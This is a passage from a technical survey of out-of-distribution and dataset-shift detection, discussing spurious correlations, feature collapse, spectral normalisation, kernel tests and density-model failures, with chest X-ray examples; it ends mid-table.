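The classifier that relies on the portable scanner's mark would confidently diagnose pneumonia from a knee X-ray taken with that scanner, because the mark alone is enough, even though the image contains no lungs. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this kind of error with the Waterbirds images. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on versions of the data in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared against the matching background. At 50%, the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

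They then tested the classifiers on scenes of land and water with no birds, which contain the shortcut but no core feature. They also used more conventional unfamiliar images, such as street numbers and indoor scenes. They scored each image with the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number.

| Birds on the matching background | FPR@95, scenes without birds | FPR@95, conventional unfamiliar images |
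|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

A stronger shortcut made detection worse for both kinds of image. Scenes without birds were harder to detect throughout, but detection worsened more for conventional images, which don't contain the shortcut. The figures are rough, since each averages only four training runs and the results for scenes without birds had standard deviations of about 12 percentage points.

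The predictions support the explanation that the classifiers relied on the background. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. In a second task, where grey hair went with being male in most training photographs, the classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

In the bird experiment, embedding scores helped much more with conventional out-of-distribution images than with scenes without birds. When 70% of birds were on the matching background, replacing the maximum softmax score with the Mahalanobis score cut the FPR@95 from 47.5% to 0.8% for conventional images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for scenes without birds. On coloured MNIST digits, the rate for images containing the shortcut fell much further, from 43.0% to 15.0%.

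These results can't show whether the Waterbirds embeddings lacked the information that a bird was missing or whether the Mahalanobis score failed to use it. An oracle trained to separate birds from empty scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Missing familiar features or new ones?

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that scores based on logits detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. This would explain both the successes and the failures of these scores.

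The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the embedding,

$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k,$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight on coordinate $j$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Training adjusts the coordinates to respond to features of the familiar classes. A new object activates fewer of these features, so its largest logit tends to be low, and the detector flags it. No coordinate has to respond to anything that is special about the new object.

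Suppose a classifier recognises a cat from ten features, each of which adds 1 to the logit for "cat". A detector flags any image whose largest logit is below 6.

| Image | Cat features present | Largest logit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 10 | No |
| Teapot | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Dog | 8 | 8 | No |
| Cat beside a teapot | 10 | 10 | No |
| Cat mostly hidden behind a sofa | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The last two rows show the kinds of failure that Dietterich and Guyer predict. The detector misses a new object if a familiar one is in the same picture, and it flags a familiar object if something hides part of it. On a chest X-ray, a rare tumour next to an ordinary pneumonia could get a high familiarity score, while an ordinary lung partly outside the frame might get a low one.

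The hypothesis fits several of the other results. The dogs passed as familiar because they had most of the features the network used for cats, and empty lakes passed because they had the water. It also explains how a classifier can flag an input whose distinctive features it doesn't encode, if the input is missing enough of the features it does encode. Single-input scores are therefore more useful than the blindness argument alone would lead one to expect, but they don't catch inputs where a new feature appears and the old ones remain.

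### Do better classifiers detect better?

The natural reply is that a better classifier has more features whose absence can be detected. Shortly before Dietterich and Guyer published their hypothesis, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to reject new classes correlates strongly with its accuracy on the classes it was trained on. The correlation held across different training objectives and architectures, and on ImageNet as well as smaller datasets. With a better classifier, a simple maximum-logit score matched or beat more elaborate methods on several benchmarks.

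The gains can be large. In a comparison on small ImageNet photographs by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.577, while the stronger classifier with the maximum-logit score reached 0.830. (Both the classifier and the score changed, so better training may not account for the whole difference.)

This finding fits the familiarity hypothesis. A network that distinguishes similar classes more accurately probably has more detailed features, and a new class is then less likely to activate all the features of a familiar one. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network can separate new classes from familiar ones, since the classifier that could not tell dogs from cats classified about 95% of familiar images correctly.

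Higher accuracy can also come with worse detection of inputs from other domains. As RoBERTa trained on its task, its accuracy rose but it became worse at detecting texts from other sources. Vaze and colleagues measured how well classifiers reject new classes, which fine-tuning also improved in the text experiments. Improving a classifier's accuracy may therefore help it detect new classes, but may not help it detect inputs from a new scanner or a different kind of document.

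Even for new classes, accuracy matters less among the most accurate models. Li and colleagues, who ran the oracle test, compared 54 ImageNet models and found that softmax detection improved almost in proportion to accuracy up to about 75%. Above that level, models with similar accuracy differed widely in detection, and their pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Their detection scores jumped with hardly any gain in accuracy, because they had already learned from the kinds of object that the test treated as unfamiliar.

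## Can the monitored model be made to keep the missing features?

A separate encoder can supply features that the monitored model lacks, but someone has to run and maintain it. Several methods try to get those features from the monitored model instead. Some change the training so that the embedding keeps more of the input. Others leave the model unchanged and look for information that it still contains but that its output doesn't reflect. Nearly all the experiments use single-input scores, so they give only indirect evidence about batch tests.

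### Preserving distances

Feature collapse occurs when a model maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The trained network mapped the whole plane onto a line and placed a point far from both clusters on top of one of them.

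A bi-Lipschitz constraint would prevent this. It requires two constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The lower bound keeps the embeddings of different inputs apart. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the embedding, which would make the classifier generalise badly. The constraint is stronger than injectivity, a property some language models have in theory, because it also sets a minimum distance between the embeddings of two different inputs.

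The usual way to impose it combines two techniques. The first is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so that each block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$. The second is spectral normalisation, which limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ never increases a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, then

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \ge \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \ge (1 - \alpha) \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

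By the same reasoning, the block cannot stretch a distance by more than a factor of $1 + \alpha$. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) multiplies these factors over all the blocks. The resulting guarantee can be weak. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, it still allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of about 58.

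To limit $\alpha$, the training program estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix after every step. This value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the program multiplies the matrix by $c / \hat\lambda$. The residual connection is essential because a layer without one could satisfy the upper limit by mapping every input to the same point.

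Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, turn this into a simple detector:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the training embeddings of each class, with its own mean and covariance matrix.
3. Flag a new input if its embedding has a low density under the mixture of these distributions.

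With a network trained on CIFAR-10, this method separated street numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a softmax score on an ordinary network. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, the AUROCs were 0.913 and 0.894. These comparisons change both the training and the score, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed.

In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced a classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an embedding moves away from the training embeddings. On the task of recognising requests that a chatbot does not support, this raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.941. Adding spectral normalisation raised it to 0.969. Spectral normalisation therefore seems to help, though less than changing the output layer did.

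### Why the guarantee fails for real image networks

The calculation above assumes that each block's output has as many dimensions as its input. Most image classifiers end with far fewer dimensions than they start with. The network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 numbers. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no map from $n$ dimensions to fewer than $n$ can be bi-Lipschitz, however it is trained.

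The formal proof uses topology, but they also give a more intuitive argument for smooth functions. If a network turns $n$ values into $m < n$ numbers, then at any image there are at least $n - m$ directions in which a small step hardly changes the embedding. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in such a direction changes it by only about $\varepsilon^2$. After $C/\varepsilon$ of these steps, chosen so that they don't cancel out, the image has moved a distance of order $C$. The embedding has moved by at most about

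$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon} \times \varepsilon^2 = C\varepsilon.$$

Smaller steps make this as small as one likes, so no positive $L_1$ can hold for every pair of images.

The theorem covers all possible images, most of which look like noise. If natural images occupy a surface of much lower dimension, a network could still preserve distances along it. But a new scanner might produce images off that surface, and preserving distances along the surface would not prevent the network from discarding what makes those images different.

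Smith and colleagues also note that developers usually set the limit $c$ between 3 and 6 because this works better, although the theory's lower bound requires a value below 1. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, warns that having to tune $c$ to balance accuracy against sensitivity to distance may discourage people from using the method.

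Smith and colleagues argue that the distance between coarse versions of two images survives. Image networks shrink their input by dropping rows and columns of pixels between layers. This can destroy patterns that alternate over a few pixels, but it preserves gradual changes, such as one side of an image being brighter than the other. Under certain conditions, residual blocks with $\alpha < 1$ also preserve these coarse differences.

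One test used pairs of clothing photographs to check whether $g$ shrank coarse distances in each block of trained networks, as the argument requires. With spectral normalisation limits below 1, it always did. With a limit of 6, it did for at least 92% of pairs in every block, and without spectral normalisation, for at least 86%. So on natural images, much of the benefit seems to come without the normalisation. A search still found very different images with nearly the same embedding. Filtering out fine patterns after every block prevented this for coarse differences, but made the classifier much less accurate.

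The constraint is likely to help the hospital with a scanner that changes the overall shading of an X-ray. It won't protect against a scanner whose texture brightens one pixel in each pair and darkens the other, because that is the finest pattern an image can contain.

### Pixel distance is not meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network would preserve only the distance that its developers chose. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this choice is hard for images and that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance. If a scanner brightens every pixel of a 224-by-224 X-ray by 10 grey levels, the distance between the old and new images is $10 \times 224 = 2{,}240$. If pneumonia causes a haze that brightens a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 20 levels, the distance is only $20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$. The minimum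 response that the lower bound guarantees is therefore less than half as large for the sign of pneumonia as for the harmless change in brightness.

Liu and colleagues reply that the constraint usually preserves a meaningful distance, because the upper bound discourages the network from responding to meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound discourages it from ignoring meaningful ones. That is the desired behavior, but the inequality does not distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones. It also doesn't make a faint feature prominent. If differences between patients move the embedding much more than the haze does, a batch test may still need thousands of images to detect the haze.

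### Reconstruction, and a conflict between the two jobs

Another approach adds a second network, a decoder, which has to reconstruct the input from the embedding during training. This does not depend on preserving distances, but *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that it does not force the embedding to keep everything in the input.

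Their simplest test used two clusters of points at the same height, so that only the horizontal position distinguished the classes. A network without residual connections discarded the height, even with an added reconstruction loss. Residual connections mostly preserved it, and relaxing the spectral normalisation gave results similar to those of residual connections alone. This also weakens a result from van Amersfoort and colleagues, who added the constraint to two existing detectors and raised the AUROC from 0.498 to 0.959 for one and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. The unconstrained versions used a different type of network, without residual connections, so the architecture may explain most of the gain.

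On images, reconstruction slightly improved detection for handwritten digits but not for harder datasets. One likely reason is that the loss is computed only on training images. If a feature hardly varies among them, omitting it barely increases the loss, and omitting a texture that only a future scanner produces doesn't increase it at all. Reconstructed CIFAR images also lacked detail, because small features contribute little to the average squared error.

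The full bi-Lipschitz constraint improved detection for digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly for CIFAR-100 or lymph node images. It also reduced accuracy on shifted data. When Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits with one of the three colour channels set to zero, the constrained networks were less accurate on the coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forced the networks to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

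A small example shows how this could happen. In a grey image, the red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$ are equal, so a network that computes $3R - G - B$ gives the same output as one that computes their average, and training on grey digits doesn't favor either. If the red channel then drops from 1 to 0 while the others stay at 1, the average falls to 0.67, but $3R - G - B$ falls to −2. A network that discards the differences between channels can't make this error.

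A pneumonia classifier should give the same diagnosis whatever texture the scanner adds, but a detector that reuses the classifier's embedding can detect the texture only if the embedding encodes it. In principle, the embedding could encode the texture and the last layer could ignore it. But if the texture never varied in training, the last layer cannot learn to ignore it from the training images.

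Developers often alter training images at random, for instance by changing their colours, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. This makes dataset shift harder to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) lists these random alterations among the reasons why embeddings lose information about style and equipment.

The conflict doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network with both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process classified 74.6% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 72.9% for an ordinary network and 72.5% for one with spectral normalisation alone. Charpentier and colleagues improved one detector's embedding by pretraining its network on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100. Its average AUROC for unfamiliar images rose from 0.817 to 0.902, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.

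### Learning from a teacher

Further training can erase what a network learned in pretraining, so Yang and colleagues add an objective meant to preserve it. Their method, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and the classifier as the student:

1. Compute the teacher's embedding $u(x)$ of each training image, the mean embedding of each class and the overall mean $\mu$.
2. Remove the directions in which the class means differ, leaving the residual $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P)(u(x) - \mu)$, where $P$ projects onto those directions.
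3. Train the student to classify the images, and train a small extra network $h$ to predict the residual from the student's embedding $z$. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the teacher's signal.

4. Discard the teacher and the extra network, so that the deployed classifier costs no more to run than before.

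To measure how much an embedding has collapsed, they use its effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the embedding's total variance along its $i$-th principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over five directions, the effective rank is 5. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, whose embedding has 2,048 coordinates.

| Training images | Classes | Effective rank, ordinary training | Effective rank, teacher-guided |
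|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 117.1 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 389.3 |

On six of the eight datasets, ordinary training left about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. Teacher-guided training raised that number on every dataset except waste.

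However, effective rank measures only spread and cannot be used to tell which features the embedding contains. A direction with very little variance among training images can still respond strongly to an unfamiliar image. With the Mahalanobis score, the ordinary colon classifier had an FPR@95 of 12.7% on images from other domains, while the food classifier had 52.2%, even though its effective rank was more than ten times as high.

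The next table gives the average FPR@95 over the eight datasets, counting unfamiliar images as the positives. Each pair of figures shows the result before and after adding the teacher.

| Student | Score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |
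| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 22.3% → 21.5% | 68.3% → 64.2% |

For the ResNet, the teacher nearly halved the Mahalanobis score's error on other domains and helped with new classes. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points for rocks and 4.8 for food, fell by 4.1 for yoga poses, and changed less elsewhere. Fine-tuned DINOv2 gained little on other domains, probably because the student started with much the same features as its teacher.

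The student still learned only part of the teacher's representation. The original DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 1.1% on other domains, though it was worse than any of the students at detecting new classes (81.2%). The student is trained on the teacher's responses to training images only, so it learns how the teacher represents variation within one domain and has to generalise from this to new scanners. Matching the teacher also doesn't require the student to learn features that the teacher lacks.

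The method could restore the haze to a classifier that relies on the scanner's mark, provided the two features sometimes disagree in the training images. Suppose the teacher encodes them as separate coordinates, each 1 or −1, and they agree in 95% of training images. The class means then differ along the direction $(1, 0.9)$, which step 2 removes. For an image with both haze and mark, almost nothing remains of the two coordinates. For an image with haze but no mark, $(1, -1)$ becomes about $(0.94, -1.05)$, so nearly everything remains. The residual therefore records whether the haze and the mark disagree, which a detector needs to notice the change in scanning policy. If they agreed in every training image, the residual would always be zero, and the teacher would add no pressure to learn the haze.

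### Recovering features that the output suppresses

If the embedding already contains the missing feature, a better score may be enough. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weights of the last layer. For each class, many coordinates of the embedding have small weights because they help to recognise other classes. An unfamiliar object may activate these coordinates in unusual ways, but the small weights limit the effect on the class's logit.

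COSTARR uses the embedding both before and after this weighting. For the predicted class $k$ with weight vector $w_k$, it forms the combined vector

$$c(x) = \big[\,\phi(x),\; w_k \odot \phi(x)\,\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. It then compares this vector with the average $\bar c_k$ for training images of that class:

$$s(x) = \lambda(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(c(x), \bar c_k)\big).$$

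Here $\lambda(x)$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Logit-based scores accept the picture of a cat beside a teapot as a cat. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding responds to cats and another to teapots, and the class "cat" gives them weights of 1 and 0. The embedding is $(1, 0)$ for an ordinary cat and $(1, 1)$ for a cat beside a teapot, so the logit for "cat" is 1 for both. The combined vectors are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.82, so COSTARR gives the second picture a lower score. If no coordinate responds to teapots, the two pictures have the same embedding and the same score.

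Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five ImageNet classifiers. They measured the whole system's accuracy at classifying familiar images and rejecting unfamiliar ones, using a threshold chosen on separate data. On NINCO, a set of photographs selected to contain no ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 reached 69.3% with COSTARR and 67.5% with the maximum softmax score. Hiera-H, a larger and more recent network, reached 78.8% with COSTARR and 74.4% with the softmax score. The gains are modest but consistent across the networks, and the method requires no retraining.

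Most of the gain seems to come from the unweighted embedding. On a related measure that covers all thresholds, the ResNet scored 0.681 on NINCO with the embedding alone, 0.365 with the weighted features alone and 0.699 with the full method. For Hiera-H, the embedding alone scored 0.809 and the full method 0.812. These results are another reason to prefer embeddings to softmax outputs, but COSTARR can't restore information that the last embedding has lost.

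### Reading earlier layers

A detector can also use an earlier layer, which contains at least as much information about the input as the layers computed from it. In the metamer experiments, people could still recognise images that matched a natural image only in the early layers, so those layers retain much of what people see.

The best layer for detecting a shift depends on the kind of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. For a vision transformer, adding features from intermediate layers improved the AUROC on every dataset tested. Textures and corrupted photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers, while the final layer was best for NINCO, which contains new kinds of object, and for drawings and other artistic versions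 of familiar objects. Earlier layers seem most useful for changes in how an image looks, such as those a new scanner causes, and least useful for new kinds of object.

This may explain why *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found at best small and inconsistent improvements from replacing the final layer with any single intermediate layer. Combining several layers worked better and steadily lowered the false-positive rate for versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It also avoids the need to pick one layer, which a developer can't do reliably without knowing which shift will occur.

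Using more layers also adds irrelevant variation, so whether they help depends on the score. In the sparse autoencoder experiments, adding intermediate layers substantially improved a nearest-neighbour score but not a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. Batch tests can also become less sensitive. Testing five layers separately with a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each layer from 5% to 1%, and detecting a simple shift in one mean then takes about 50% more images.

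A detector that reads earlier layers can use features that the network computes and later discards, which no score on the last embedding can do. It still misses anything lost before the image reaches the network. For example, if the hospital's software shrinks each X-ray from 2,000 pixels across to 224, it may remove a scanner's fine texture.

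## What do detectors on independent encoders or raw inputs miss?

A detector that does not depend on the monitored model can find changes that the model's representations omit, but it can miss others. Tests on raw inputs need more data as the number of dimensions grows, and density models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. An independent encoder may discard information that its training did not require it to keep. No detector that receives only inputs can find pure concept drift.

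### Kernel tests in many dimensions

A raw image contains all the information in any representation computed from it, but testing it directly is statistically difficult. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a simple case. Suppose the old inputs have $d$ independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift moves the mean of one coordinate by $\delta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between new and old inputs, which measures how much evidence of the shift each new input provides on average, is $\delta^2/2$ for any $d$.

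MMD does not stay the same. With the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/\gamma^2)$, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1 + 2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

The usual bandwidth $\gamma$ is the median distance between points, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Setting $\gamma = \sqrt{d}$ gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{e\,(d+2)}.$$

The signal shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, because the one coordinate that moved accounts for a smaller part of the distance between two images as $d$ grows. The random error in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the batch has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the same power. The table gives approximate figures for a shift of one standard deviation and a detection rate of 80%. A test on only the coordinate that moved would need 16 images per batch.

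| Coordinates | MMD² | Images needed per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 0.00036 | 240 |
| 50,176 (224 × 224 pixels) | 0.000007 | 1,600 |

In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, the power of MMD tests fell as dimension increased, at every bandwidth they tried. They attribute the belief that power does not fall partly to a theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with dimension. The theorem is correct, but it does not guarantee power when MMD itself approaches zero.

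Earlier experiments had also seemed to show that power stays high as dimensions are added. In one of them, the shift moved every coordinate by the same amount, so each added dimension gave more evidence of the shift. Reddi and colleagues consider this an unfair test of the method, but some real shifts are similar. A scanner that brightens the whole X-ray changes every pixel, and a kernel test on raw pixels may detect that change easily. A faint change in one corner of the lung is closer to the case in the table. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so a real image behaves as though it had fewer dimensions than pixels.

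### When only the combination changes

Testing each pixel or feature separately avoids some of this loss but cannot detect a change in how features occur together, such as the haze and the scanner's mark becoming independent. MMD can in principle detect such a change, but when there are many dimensions it is much less sensitive to a changed correlation than to a changed mean.

This is because, for MMD, a new correlation between two coordinates is the same as a change in the variance of two coordinates. The correlation spreads the points out along one diagonal and draws them together along the other, and the Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, which rotation preserves. Reddi and colleagues find that for changes in variance, MMD² falls as $1/d^2$ at the usual bandwidth. With the same random error as before, the batch has to grow as $d^{1.5}$. With a hundred times as many dimensions,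 a test needs about ten times as many inputs to detect a changed mean and about a thousand times as many to detect a changed correlation.

Related tests based on distance correlation, which measures whether two sets of variables depend on each other, have the same weakness. Their power dropped when Reddi and colleagues added unrelated variables while keeping the number of correlated pairs fixed. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) adds that, in high dimensions, these tests have only trivial power if the dependence is nonlinear and leaves the individual variables uncorrelated. A domain classifier can do better by learning which combination of variables to use, but it may need thousands of new images to do so.

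### When street numbers look more probable than photographs

A density model estimates $p(x)$, which measures how concentrated the training data are around an input $x$. A detector can flag inputs where this estimate is low. The model needs no labels and, unlike a classifier, has to account for the whole image.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a network that computes densities exactly, on one set of images and applied it to another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

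| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (street numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low densities would be less likely to flag the street numbers than the photographs it was trained on. The same happened with two other types of density model, and with Glow when it was trained on faces or ImageNet.

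A model trained on street numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this difference mainly by how much the pixel values in each dataset vary. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 3,072 independent coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its density is highest where every coordinate is 0, but almost all real inputs are far from that point. They typically lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away, because small deviations in thousands of coordinates add up. New images whose coordinates have a standard deviation of only 0.25 lie about 14 units away, so their log density is about 2,100 bits higher than that of familiar inputs. For the same reason, a model trained on X-rays could give a blank grey picture a higher density than any X-ray.

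One fix is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) does this for small batches. The method fails when Glow is trained on photographs of faces and tested on CIFAR images, because the two sets of densities overlap almost completely. The log density is itself a representation, a single number computed from the input. If faces and CIFAR images have the same distribution of log densities, no test on that number can tell them apart.

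Researchers are still trying to fix this problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reviews attempts that compare two density models or correct for image complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps the likelihoods from every node in the model instead of reducing them to one number, and compares whole batches.

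### Would a perfect density model be enough?

One might blame these failures on inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model knew the true density, because a density depends on how someone chose to record the data. If an invertible function $f$ converts one format to another, the density changes by

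$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

Suppose the average brightness of a hospital's X-rays is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the software stores the square of the brightness instead, the density at an original brightness of $b$ becomes $1/(2b)$. That is 5 for a dark image with $b = 0.1$ and 0.56 for a bright one with $b = 0.9$. The bright image now seems nine times as unusual as the dark one, although the patients and images have not changed.

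Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable $f$ can give every point any desired density. They also show that an invertible map can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. In their simplest example, nearly all pixels are close to black, with colours spread over a cube 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but these occupy a cube only 1 unit wide, so their density is as high as that of the black ones. Even with the true density, the detector flags only the dark grey pixels.

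Nobody chooses a file format to mislead a detector, so these constructions prove only that detection is not guaranteed. They also do not apply to every raw-input detector. An invertible change of format preserves the total variation distance between old and new inputs, so it does not limit what a batch test could detect in principle.

A score that divides the density by a second, "background" density also doesn't depend on the format. But the developer has to choose the background density, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

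Li and colleagues, who ran the oracle test, give an example of how much depends on that guess. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model is centred at 0 and separates the two with an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left of 0 fits the familiar data poorly, but its AUROC is 0.921 because it scores larger values as more unusual. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would stay at 0.855.

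The same thing can happen with trained networks. Detection steadily improved as Li and colleagues made a density model of ImageNet embeddings less accurate. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained density models usually detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. A developer therefore can't choose a density model for monitoring by how well it fits the familiar data.

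### The label blindness theorem

Independent encoders avoid many of these problems by reducing an image to a few hundred or thousand useful numbers. But their training also determines which features they keep. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe conditions under which an encoder trained without labels learns nothing about the labels that matter. The theorem resembles the one on domain feature collapse, with the roles reversed. It makes these assumptions:

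1. The input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. The encoder's training task $y_1$, such as matching two altered copies of an image, depends only on $x_1$. The label $y_2$ depends only on $x_2$.
3. The representation $z$ keeps everything the training task needs, so $I(x; y_1 \mid z) = 0$.
4. Training compresses the rest as far as possible, by minimising $I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1)$.

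Under these assumptions, $I(x_2; z) = 0$, because any information about $x_2$ would make the representation larger without helping with the training task. It follows that $I(y_2; z) = 0$.

Suppose an encoder is trained to recognise whether two altered X-rays came from the same patient. If rib shape is enough to do this, and is unrelated to pneumonia, training does not require the encoder to represent the haze that pneumonia causes. Training only on healthy patients would not help, because their rib shapes have the same distribution and so the task is the same.

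Batch tests would therefore be unable to detect a change in prevalence alone. The representation has the same distribution for sick and healthy patients, so changing their proportions doesn't change its overall distribution.

The argument is less complete for new classes, the theorem's main subject, because it applies only to the training distribution, as does the theorem on domain feature collapse. An encoder could ignore all differences among its training diseases and still respond strongly to a disease it had never seen. The assumptions allow this, although nothing in the encoder's training would encourage it.

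Complete compression and exact independence are also unrealistic. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to encoders that retain a little information about the label. As with domain feature collapse, having so little information is a greater problem for single inputs than for batches. The chest X-ray experiments fit a partial loss of label information better than a total loss, since a test on a self-supervised embedding still detected many changes in pneumonia prevalence.

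### Testing for label blindness

Benchmarks usually take familiar and unfamiliar images from different datasets, so a detector can succeed by using features unrelated to the label. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues withheld a random quarter of the classes in a single dataset and used them as the unfamiliar images, a setup they call adjacent OOD detection. It resembles the later tests of new classes within one domain, where the original DINOv2 did poorly.

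The three datasets cover faces with seven expressions, 196 car models, and 101 kinds of food. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three random splits, for a classifier trained with labels and for several methods that did not use the datasets' labels.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
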